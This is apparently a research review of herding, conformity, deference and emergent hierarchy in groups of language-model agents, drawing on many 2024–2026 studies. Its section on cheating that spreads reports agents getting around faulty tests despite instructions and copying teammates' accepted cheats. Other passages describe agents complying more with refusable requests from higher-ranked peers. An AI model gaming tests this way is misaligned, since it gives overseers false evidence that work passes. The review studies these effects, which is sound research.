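Whether a small lead grows or fades depends on how strongly the agents copy each other. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured the strength of copying in groups where every agent ran the same model and held one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as k and z. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier opinion.

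Let m be the lead of the first opinion, the number of agents who hold it minus the number who hold the other, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1. In nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was approximately

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority.

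If every agent answered once more, the expected new lead would be 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm), which is close to βm when the lead is small. With β = 0.8, a lead of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 and keeps shrinking toward zero. With β = 2, it grows to 0.20, then to 0.38, and settles near 0.96, with 98% of the agents on one side. The critical value is therefore β = 1. Random choices keep breaking up any majority when β is below 1, while above 1 most agents end up choosing the same option even though neither is better.

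A group of N agents needs a β of about ½ ln N to reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models has a largest group that can agree without a leader: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

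More capable models followed the majority more in this experiment, but herded less in the music experiment. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent choosing between k and z has no information except the others' choices, while an agent choosing songs can read the lyrics. A more capable model may be better both at noticing that only agreement matters in the first task and at judging the songs for itself in the second.

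### Majorities that hold against the agents' own preference

Most real choices are between options that a model does not see as equal. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs, and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

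A positive h means that the model leans toward the first opinion. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a group that starts with a large majority for the second opinion can stay there indefinitely. The bias is weak enough when its size is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2 the limit is 0.27. At h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 94% of agents still hold it once the group settles, because the overwhelming majority each agent sees outweighs its preference for the first.

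More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex always moved toward self-identification. When about 90% of the agents started out favoring biological sex, almost every group stayed there. Gemma groups always ended up favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. Simulations of 20 pairs per model, with 95% of agents starting on the side the model disfavors, matched the predicted boundary.

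Outsiders can also create a majority that lasts after they leave. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion they had pushed it into. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change, but for some pairs, adding fewer than 10% of the group's size was enough.

"Misalignment" is a strong word for this, because it means only that a group holds an opinion its members would not have reached if opinions had started evenly split, and some of the choices were as minor as pizza or pasta. The agents had no arguments, no memory and, in most cases, no room to reason. The prompt showed each agent a list of opinions and asked for its own in brackets, which made this a nearly pure test of copying. Agents who discuss a question may well be less likely to get stuck in such an opinion.

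Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied similar mathematics to debates with realistic tasks. In the model, J is the strength of an agent's tendency to agree with its peers, T is random noise, and collective bias appears once J/T exceeds 1. Okawa used the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, as T. Ten GPT-4.1 nano agents put together stock portfolios over seven rounds. At low temperatures, the group came to share a modest initial preference for American stocks within one or two rounds, and at higher temperatures it resisted that preference better. In groups of three to ten agents, bias increases gradually as J/T rises, because chance matters too much for a sharp threshold. Mixing agents with different behavior made the increase even more gradual and reduced the bias.

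The evidence on the effect of temperature is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant effect between 0.1 and 0.5, and none up to 1.0 in their earlier study. Okawa varied it from 0 to 1.5 and called it a key driver. Temperature has little effect on a one-word answer if the model is nearly certain of the word, whereas a portfolio involves many uncertain choices. Raising the temperature is therefore not a dependable way to reduce herding. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, herding was similar at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

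Agents can also agree because of bias, with hardly any copying. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a square grid, let them answer yes or no after seeing their neighbors' answers, and estimated the effects of bias and of neighbors separately. In the models tested, bias had a much stronger effect than neighbors. The choice of words may have contributed, since language models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". The study of group size used meaningless letters for this reason. A unanimous group is not evidence of a cascade until someone has checked what its members would choose alone.

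How readily an agent copies its contacts can depend on how many it has, even when the proportion sharing a post is the same. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents running one small model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts, the accounts it followed, had done so. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts misjudged how widely posts spread, and the errors were largest in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others. A developer who measures copying in a single large group therefore can't assume that the result will hold in a network.

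### Conventions and committed minorities

In the naming game, pairs of agents score points for choosing the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with four models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). Each agent remembered its last five meetings, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single name, and in three of the four models they did so by the fifteenth round.

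The researchers studied Llama 3.1 70B with only two names, Q and M, to find out why groups favor certain names even when individual agents do not. In their first meeting, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They were still neutral in their second, because they almost always repeated a name that had matched and dropped one that had not. The bias appeared in the third meeting, where agents chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had played M against Q, then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time, but when the two names were exchanged, they went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A test of the model's first choice would have missed this bias, because it appeared only after certain histories.

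The follow-up paper *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override the original. The effect also depends on group size, but not in simple proportion to it.

Once a group had settled on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, who always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone varied widely. In Llama 3 70B, 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the less favored name. In Llama 2 70B, overturning a convention could take as many as 67%. In Llama 3.1 70B, the group abandoned the less favored name without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people point to about 25%. So a convention that looks settled may be very easy to overturn, depending on which name the group settled on.

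### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also copy behavior that their instructions forbid. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited getting around the test and told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

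When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing just one cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

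Vaid interprets the accepted cheat as a norm, a sign of what the group tolerates. The experiments suggest that approval matters a great deal, but it is less clear that the approval has to come from a group. When lone agents read one sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The record also showed agents a method that worked. An anonymous example raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had passed made no difference. The best sign of a social effect is a smaller difference between agents who were shown the same cheat with different attributions. All 84 copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when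 it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Cheating could also carry over to another task. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect stayed within the conversation.

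To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code from six neighbors with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents were more likely to cheat if at least one neighbor had cheated (44%) than if none had (2%). Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating, because in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. On another problem, agents cheated in none of their 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

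Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, early warnings limited cheating to 12%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

### Acting alike without copying

Agents that run the same model often make the same choice without seeing what the others chose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples under the heading of conformity. When 30 agents started working on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents asked to write fiction on any subject repeatedly gave their first story the same title. In a test with limited bandwidth, agents flooded a shared job queue, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

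The agents were alike from the start, and none changed its answer to match a majority, so most of this is not conformity in the psychological sense. Hiding agents' choices from one another would stop a cascade, but it would not make identical models choose differently. It could even make matters worse where agents need to see what others are doing to avoid doing the same.

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to herding. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each fact that favored the right one was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents that voted wrongly would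 have been conforming if they shared their private facts and then gave way to the others, but not if they withheld those facts, and the votes alone don't show which happened.

### Where copying helps

Copying is useful when the choice is arbitrary and everyone gains from making the same one, as with names, file formats and rules for taking turns. The agents in the naming game could score only by matching, and copying let them agree without a leader. In such cases a developer wants a majority force above the critical value, and a model with a weaker force would need a manager or a fixed rule. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on common practices, which might have kept the job queue from being overloaded.

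Reading peers' work can also help agents do different things. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, and some came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Groups running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. But the groups could search more widely, and in the code that both methods covered, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both found more than either did alone.

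For questions with a right answer, copying does the most harm when it happens before agents have recorded their own judgments. A developer can collect those judgments first and show the tally afterwards. In the music experiment, agents that saw no counts produced nearly the same ranking every time. Judging independently keeps the group's result from depending on which agent goes first, but it doesn't correct a bias that every copy of the model shares.

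## Deference to titles, experts and stronger models

In the experiments on copying, all peers had equal status. In a working team, the prompt may call one agent the lead reviewer and another an assistant, and the two may run models of different ability. An agent may defer to a peer because of its title, even if the peer's answers are no better. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of title and ability, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the title in the prompt.

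### How a title enters the prompt

Barkett had pairs of models rate film reviews and then let them revise their ratings. Each model's system prompt described its own rank and background, and a later message described its partner's education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise. The models may therefore have responded to their partner's title, their own, or both. Batra and colleagues described only the peer and gave no rank to the model being tested, so their method isolates the effect of the peer's title.

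By Barkett's definition, a model defers if its second rating moves more than 0.01 toward its partner's first rating. The effect of rank is the difference between the two sides:

gap = P(lower-ranked model defers) − P(higher-ranked model defers)

Taking the difference between the two models' rates cancels out anything that makes both models revise, such as Barkett's final prompt, in which they read that many raters find a partner's judgment helpful. But a gap of zero can mean that both models always defer or that neither ever does, so the two rates are needed to distinguish these cases.

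### Seniors, juniors and unequal models

With two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the junior deferred 59% of the time and the senior 24%, a gap of 35 points, compared with 2 points between equals. Compared with equal standing, the junior title raised deference by 15 points and the senior title lowered it by 18.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. In a pilot, Barkett listed only credentials and expertise and found a 6-point gap, too small to distinguish from chance. The 35-point gap appeared after he added explicit roles and stated whose "judgment takes precedence." A model that defers because of such a statement is following an instruction, which is usually what a developer wants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models follow an assigned chain of command than that they defer to prestige.

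Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model.

| Titles | GPT-4.1-nano (stronger) defers | GPT-3.5-turbo (weaker) defers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger model is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Weaker model is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

The stronger model deferred half as often when it had the senior title, while the weaker model deferred about as often with any title. Giving the weaker model the higher rank had almost no effect on either model. Expectation states theory, on which the design is based, would predict that the higher rank gives the weaker model some influence.

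Barkett's explanation is that the models have an implicit sense of their relative ability, which a title cannot override. But a model that sensed its advantage should have deferred less often when there was no difference in rank, and the first two rows of the table show that the stronger model deferred as often as the weaker one. A simpler explanation may be that, of the two models, only GPT-4.1-nano responds to being called senior.

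Barkett's way of counting may also explain why deference was so much higher in mixed pairs than in identical ones. The rate is a share of all trials, including those in which both models gave the same first rating and so had nothing to defer to. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. If the different models disagreed in only slightly more than 77% of trials, both were already deferring nearly as often as they could, and a junior title could not have raised the rate much further.

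Both models are small or old by current standards, and they performed only one task, with one exchange per pair. Barkett reports how often the ratings changed but not whether they became more accurate.

### Rank in longer conversations

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested milder cues. They gave each pair of agents personas from one of 14 unequal job pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and let them talk for up to 15 turns. The six models ranged from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.

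People tend to adapt their style of speech to those who rank above them. To test whether agents do the same, the researchers measured how often each agent used eight kinds of words, including articles and pronouns. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk among themselves and 4% when teachers do. A principal talking to a teacher is matching the teacher's style if its pronoun rate is closer to 4% than to 1%. In the four open-weight models, agents of both ranks matched their partners on six or seven of the eight kinds. The lower-ranked agents matched slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two GPT models matched on about four, roughly what random variation would produce. They did reproduce another human habit, in which the higher-ranked speaker says "we" more and "I" less.

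To measure persuasion, the researchers began conversations with arguments from an existing dataset and varied whether the persuader was the higher- or lower-ranked agent. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent had been persuaded. Higher-ranked persuaders succeeded more often in every model, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, they succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 25.0% for lower-ranked persuaders. In a similar test, one agent asked the other for something it should refuse. Agents complied 2.0 to 3.7 points more often when the requester outranked them. GPT-5 agents complied with 7.4% of requests from higher-ranked agents and 5.2% of those from lower-ranked ones.

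The advantage of rank in persuasion was smaller in larger models. It fell from 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.6 in the 70B version, and from 4.7 to 1.8 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. The evidence for a similar pattern in compliance is weaker. The compliance gap for Llama 3.1 70B was 1.1 points in the comparison by size but 2.1 in the main results, about the same as for the 8B version. GPT-4.1 had the largest compliance gap of the six models.

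The listener's deference is not the only possible explanation for these differences. The persuader wrote its own lines after the opening arguments, and a model may argue more forcefully when playing a principal than when playing a teacher. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only about four fifths of the conversations they checked. Random errors in those verdicts would tend to hide a gap, but GPT-5 could create one if rank influenced its judgments.

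When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no authority effect, higher-ranked persuaders succeeded 1.8% of the time and lower-ranked ones 1.6%. The gap nearly vanished, but only because persuasion rarely worked any more, presumably even when the argument was good.

### What a title does to the agent that holds it

In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, a question with no fixed answer. One agent, called "General Public", spoke first, and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or specialist. The researchers compared the General Public agent's verdicts after turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the titled agent's verdict after turn 2.

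Almost all the rise in agreement came by turn 4, before the titled agent had spoken more than twice. On a set of 80 examples, average agreement for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rose from 82% at turn 1 to 93% at turn 4, and was 94% at turns 8 and 12. For GPT-4o, it rose from 67% to 73% by turn 4 and stayed there.

Two agents without titles might also converge, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They took conversations between two untitled agents and changed only the second agent's label. In DeepSeek R1, the second agent agreed with the first agent's opening verdict 94% of the time without a title and 80% to 88% of the time with one. By turn 4, agreement was about 98% either way. The title mainly made the second agent less likely to accept the first agent's opinion, and when they disagreed, the first agent usually adopted the second's.

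Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that authority works because its holders keep their positions while ordinary agents are willing to change theirs. They used the titled agent's verdict only from turn 2, so their data show that this agent starts out more independent, but not that it remains so. In GPT-4o, a title reduced initial agreement much more, from 91% to between 54% and 74% for most titles. Some of that drop probably reflects indecision, because GPT-4o's titled agents scored the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases in the first experiment. Untitled agents tended to move away from these ties.

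The researchers also report that experts and respected figures have more influence than holders of formal office. This fits their results for GPT-4o, where agreement on the 80 examples rose by an average of about 2 points for judges, foremen and managers, and by about 8 points for the other titles. The DeepSeek R1 results contradict the claim, however, because the average rise was between 10 and 12 points for all three kinds of authority.

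### Stronger peers and expert opinions

An agent can also give way to a more capable peer that has no title. In an experiment by Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, one agent read the answers and reasons of five peers, identified only by number, and gave the final answer. The researchers had instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong option, with invented evidence if necessary. When three peers did so, an agent running Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as the researchers replaced those peers, one by one, with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. An agent running the 14B model gained accuracy as they replaced its opponents with the 7B model. In one example, four peers running the 7B model were right and one running the 14B model was wrong, and the deciding agent followed the wrong one. (The researchers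 chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often that happens.)

Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the agent could see only the text. A simpler description is that stronger models write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Being persuaded by a good argument is usually sensible, but it fails here because the researchers chose the conclusion in advance. Ability was not the only factor, since on several tasks the 14B Qwen model misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did.

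Other results are harder to defend as sensible updating. Lengthening a single wrong peer's explanation from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on questions whose answers were clear from the accompanying text. Instructing wrong peers to present themselves as experienced, reliable experts also lowered the 14B model's accuracy on academic questions, but not the 7B model's. The prompt probably encouraged deference throughout, since it included instructions to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain the reasons.

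How far an agent should yield to an expert depends on how sure it is of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this in seven models, although their experts were people cited by a user instead of peer agents. They first asked each ten-option question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers that went to each option. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The model then answered a version with four options, and the researchers suggested a fifth, always wrong, which it could adopt.

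On economics questions, GPT-5.4 adopted the suggestion 5.5% of the time when H was 0 and 21.9% of the time when H was higher. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it 7.0% and 77.2% of the time, respectively. Attributing the suggestion to a panel of senior economists generally made the models more likely to adopt it. For Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5-32B, this was true even when the model had always given the same answer. For GPT-5.4, the attribution changed only how steeply switching increased with uncertainty, which is closer to how a careful person would treat an expert.

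Guo and colleagues classify switching at H = 0 as pure sycophancy, meaning that the model gives way to the user despite being certain. This probably overstates the sycophancy, because the four-option version of each question contained the right answer and only three of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random. If a model always gave the same wrong answer to the full question, that answer had a two-thirds chance of being missing from the four-option version. When it was missing, the model had to choose an option it had never favored, and could reasonably be open to another. This may partly explain why switching at H = 0 averaged 29% on medical diagnosis but only 10% on economics.

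### Comparing a peer's influence with its accuracy

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) points out that studies of sycophancy generally start with a correct model and put it under pressure. To test whether an agent defers to the right peers, researchers need peers that differ in accuracy as well as title.

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and its mistakes are independent of its peers'. If a peer with accuracy a disagrees, the probability that the peer is right is

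0.2a / [0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)]

Suppose also that the agent switches to a senior peer's answer 60% of the time and to a trainee's 25% of the time, regardless of how accurate either peer is. These rates are invented but close to those of Barkett's identical models. The last three columns below cover only the questions on which the two disagree.

| Peer | Peer's accuracy | Peer is right | Agent ends up right | Best possible |
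|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 95% | 83% | 57% | 83% |
| Trainee | 95% | 83% | 34% | 83% |
| Senior | 60% | 27% | 45% | 73% |
| Trainee | 60% | 27% | 61% | 73% |

The best policy is to always switch to the peer that is 95% accurate and never to the one that is 60% accurate, regardless of title. This agent's most harmful mistake is ignoring the accurate trainee. It is biased toward titles, since a senior title raises its switching rate by 35 points when accuracy is held fixed, while accuracy makes no difference when the title is held fixed.

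Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record mattered more than its title, and that a title could even count against a peer with a poor record. Describing such a peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public moved the margin away from the peer's answer by 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.10 in Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers could also tell from Qwen3.5-9B's internal state whether the peer was described as a professor, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the title changed that model's answers very little, so detecting rank in a model's internal state does not show that the model relies on it.

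A developer who wants agents to weigh peers by accuracy would have to measure each peer's accuracy, preferably on the same kind of question, and keep the peers from controlling the record.

### Why calling a capable model senior can backfire

A stronger model can learn something from a weaker one. Suppose two raters make independent errors, and the weaker rater's errors have twice the variance of the stronger one's. The most accurate weighted average gives the weaker rating a weight of one third, and its error variance is a third lower than the stronger rater's alone. The stronger model should therefore move a third of the way toward its partner whenever they differ. Barkett's measure would count this as deference in every disagreement, so a fall in the stronger model's deference from 76% to 37% probably means it gave up useful information. His results do not show how much accuracy the model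 lost.

When the answer options are fixed, whether a model should keep its answer or switch to a peer's depends on the question. A strong model that is right 90% of the time should usually keep its answer when a peer that is right 70% of the time disagrees. But if the strong model has only a 60% chance of being right on a particular two-option question, and the peer's chance is still 70%, the peer is right in 61% of disagreements and the strong model should switch. A senior title encourages the strong model to keep its answer in both cases. The same problem can arise when a weaker model reviews a stronger one's work and finds a real mistake.

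Some protection for the stronger model is still useful. *When Order Matters* (2026) varied only the speaking order in debates where agents take turns. When the stronger agent spoke after weaker ones, it had much less influence and the group was less accurate. The researchers conclude that the stronger agent needs enough resistance to maintain its position without suppressing useful contributions from the others. Letting it speak first gives it more influence without telling it that its judgment takes precedence. But the weaker agents then read its answer before giving their own and may copy its mistakes.

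## Leaders and rankings that nobody assigned

Some agents can end up with more influence than others even when no prompt gives any of them a title. An emergent hierarchy is unequal influence that nobody assigned, and that is both stable over time and larger than chance would produce. The last two conditions are needed because some agent will always have the most influence in any short stretch of work, even if only by chance.

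Dominance hierarchies also form among agents that aren't language models. Rachum and colleagues reported at the AAMAS conference in 2024 that agents trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, formed hierarchies similar to those of chickens and mice. Those agents learned whom to yield to through repeated contests. Language models usually don't learn while they work, so a ranking among them has to come from differences between the models or from the text they read.

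### Measuring influence among four agents

Suppose four agents without titles answer a long series of questions. Each answers alone, reads the others' answers and may then switch. The table shows 40 switches, grouped by which agent switched and whose answer it adopted.

| Agent that switched | To A's answer | To B's answer | To C's answer | To D's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
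| B | 7 | – | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | – | 2 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of influence | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Average share after shuffling | 30% | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

A researcher can see what chance would produce by shuffling the names, so that the source of each switch is picked at random from the three agents other than the one that switched. B, C and D made 36 switches in total, and a third of those would go to A by chance, so A would average 12 after shuffling. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffled tables gives any agent 22 or more switches, so A's lead is very unlikely to be luck.

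Batra and colleagues use this kind of shuffle for statistics that can only be positive, and they keep everything from the same question together. That grouping makes sense here too, because if B, C and D all adopt A's answer to one question, they may all be responding to one good argument. Counting three separate events would then overstate the evidence.

The table doesn't show whether A's lead lasted. If A received 12 of the first 20 switches and 10 of the last 20, the lead lasted. If the split was 19 and 3, A led early and then lost the lead. The record also has to be long enough to show slow changes. In the simulated economy of *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), the ranking of agents by wealth after two weeks was almost the same as at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks.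 A ranking by influence could look just as permanent in a short test, although influence is different from wealth.

Some of the switches to A's answer might have happened without A's messages. If 8 of the 22 switches recur when the agents reconsider alone, which is the control Batra and colleagues used, the messages account for only about 14. The researcher also needs a rule for answers that two agents share, such as splitting the credit between them.

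Even a real and lasting hierarchy isn't necessarily a bias. If A is right much more often than the others, it may deserve 55% of the influence.

### Speaking order, ability and personality

*When Order Matters* measured influence in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents took turns for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. The researchers also recorded each model's answer when it worked alone. They defined the stronger agent's influence as the share of questions on which the team's answer matched that agent's solo answer, counting only questions where the two models' solo answers differed and the team's answer matched one of them. About 45% of questions met both conditions.

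Across ten pairs of models and four tests, the stronger agent's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Team accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

The researchers call this first-speaker bias, but the two orders also differ in who faces a majority. A stronger agent that speaks last has read answers from two copies of the weaker model, which will often agree with each other. When the stronger agent speaks first, the second agent reads only one opinion, and the third may read two that agree. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from ordinary conformity. A debate between two agents would show how much of the advantage remains without a majority.

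First speakers probably gain influence because the others read their answers before writing their own, much as early choices can start a cascade. The position of the text in the prompt is a less likely explanation. *When Order Matters* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that rearranged independently written answers, in which the later ones had more influence. In Batra and colleagues' label swap, moving a text hardly changed its effect.

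Ability also added to an agent's influence. The stronger agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last and was outnumbered two to one, and speaking last reduced its influence less when the gap in ability was larger. Much of this influence was justified, because the stronger models were right 62.3% of the time when answering alone, compared with 41.3% for the weaker ones.

The researchers then kept the stronger agent last and used prompts to make one side more or less agreeable. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

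| Prompt | Stronger agent's influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Stronger agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weaker agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weaker agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Influence always moved toward the less agreeable side, but giving the stronger agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. Making it less agreeable and the weaker agents more agreeable raised its influence to 71.4%, compared with 68.4% when only the stronger agent's prompt changed, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

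The researchers found no consistent difference between prompts for high and low extraversion, but in all four conditions the side that received the prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence. The additional instructions may have weakened an agent's position regardless of their content.

A developer who sets an agent's personality may decide which agent leads without naming a leader. For example, asking for a polite, accommodating agent could unintentionally lower that agent's influence.

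### Division of labor and rank

Division of labor is different from rank, which depends on whose proposals the others follow. A writer, a programmer and a tester can have separate jobs and an equal say. Several studies of self-organizing agents provide good evidence of separate jobs but much less evidence of rank.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat to plan a food delivery app or a festival. Each agent's prompt contained only its own name and the names of the others. Across 208 runs under 12 conditions, two AI judges labeled 13,786 messages for behavior such as taking the lead, agreeing or making small talk. The average similarity between agents' behavior profiles was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model, where 1 means identical.

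Agents differed in how often they took the lead, but the labels do not record whether anyone followed. El Kandoussi argues that the roles arise from interaction, because 64.3% of messages showed any of the labeled behaviors when agents worked in groups, compared with only 4.2% when they worked alone. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with.

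El Kandoussi also tested whether agents treat a model's name as a kind of reputation. In one condition, agents saw names such as GPT-OSS 120B instead of neutral labels. Their profiles became more alike, with a similarity of 0.77. They discussed technical details more, led and agreed less, and no model came to dominate. A developer who mixes models to get varied contributions may therefore do better with neutral names.

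In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared teams whose agents chose their own roles with teams in which a coordinator assigned roles and the other agents then worked at the same time. The agents that chose their own roles worked sequentially, in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI judge gave the sequential teams an average score of 0.875, 14% higher than the coordinated teams' 0.767. The difference was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

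These designs differ in more than the presence of a boss. Agents in the sequential teams could build on finished work, while those under a coordinator worked without seeing one another's results. A pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini suggests that this was important:

| Design | What agents see before they work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
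| Coordinator | Roles assigned by one agent | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | Roles the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared memory | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Two other designs without a coordinator performed worst, below the one that had a coordinator. Access to finished work may therefore explain the sequential teams' advantage better than the lack of a coordinator does.

Dochkina also reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously, but measures them by "hierarchy depth", the longest chain of agents that depend on one another's work. An assembly line would score high on this measure even if nobody on the line could give orders. The roles were also unstable, as groups of eight agents invented new ones for each task and used 5,006 different role names across the experiments.

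*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring rank. In its simulated village, 18 agents produced three goods over 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each round, agents could suggest how others should divide their labor, and then each agent decided for itself. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely the others' decisions matched its suggestions.

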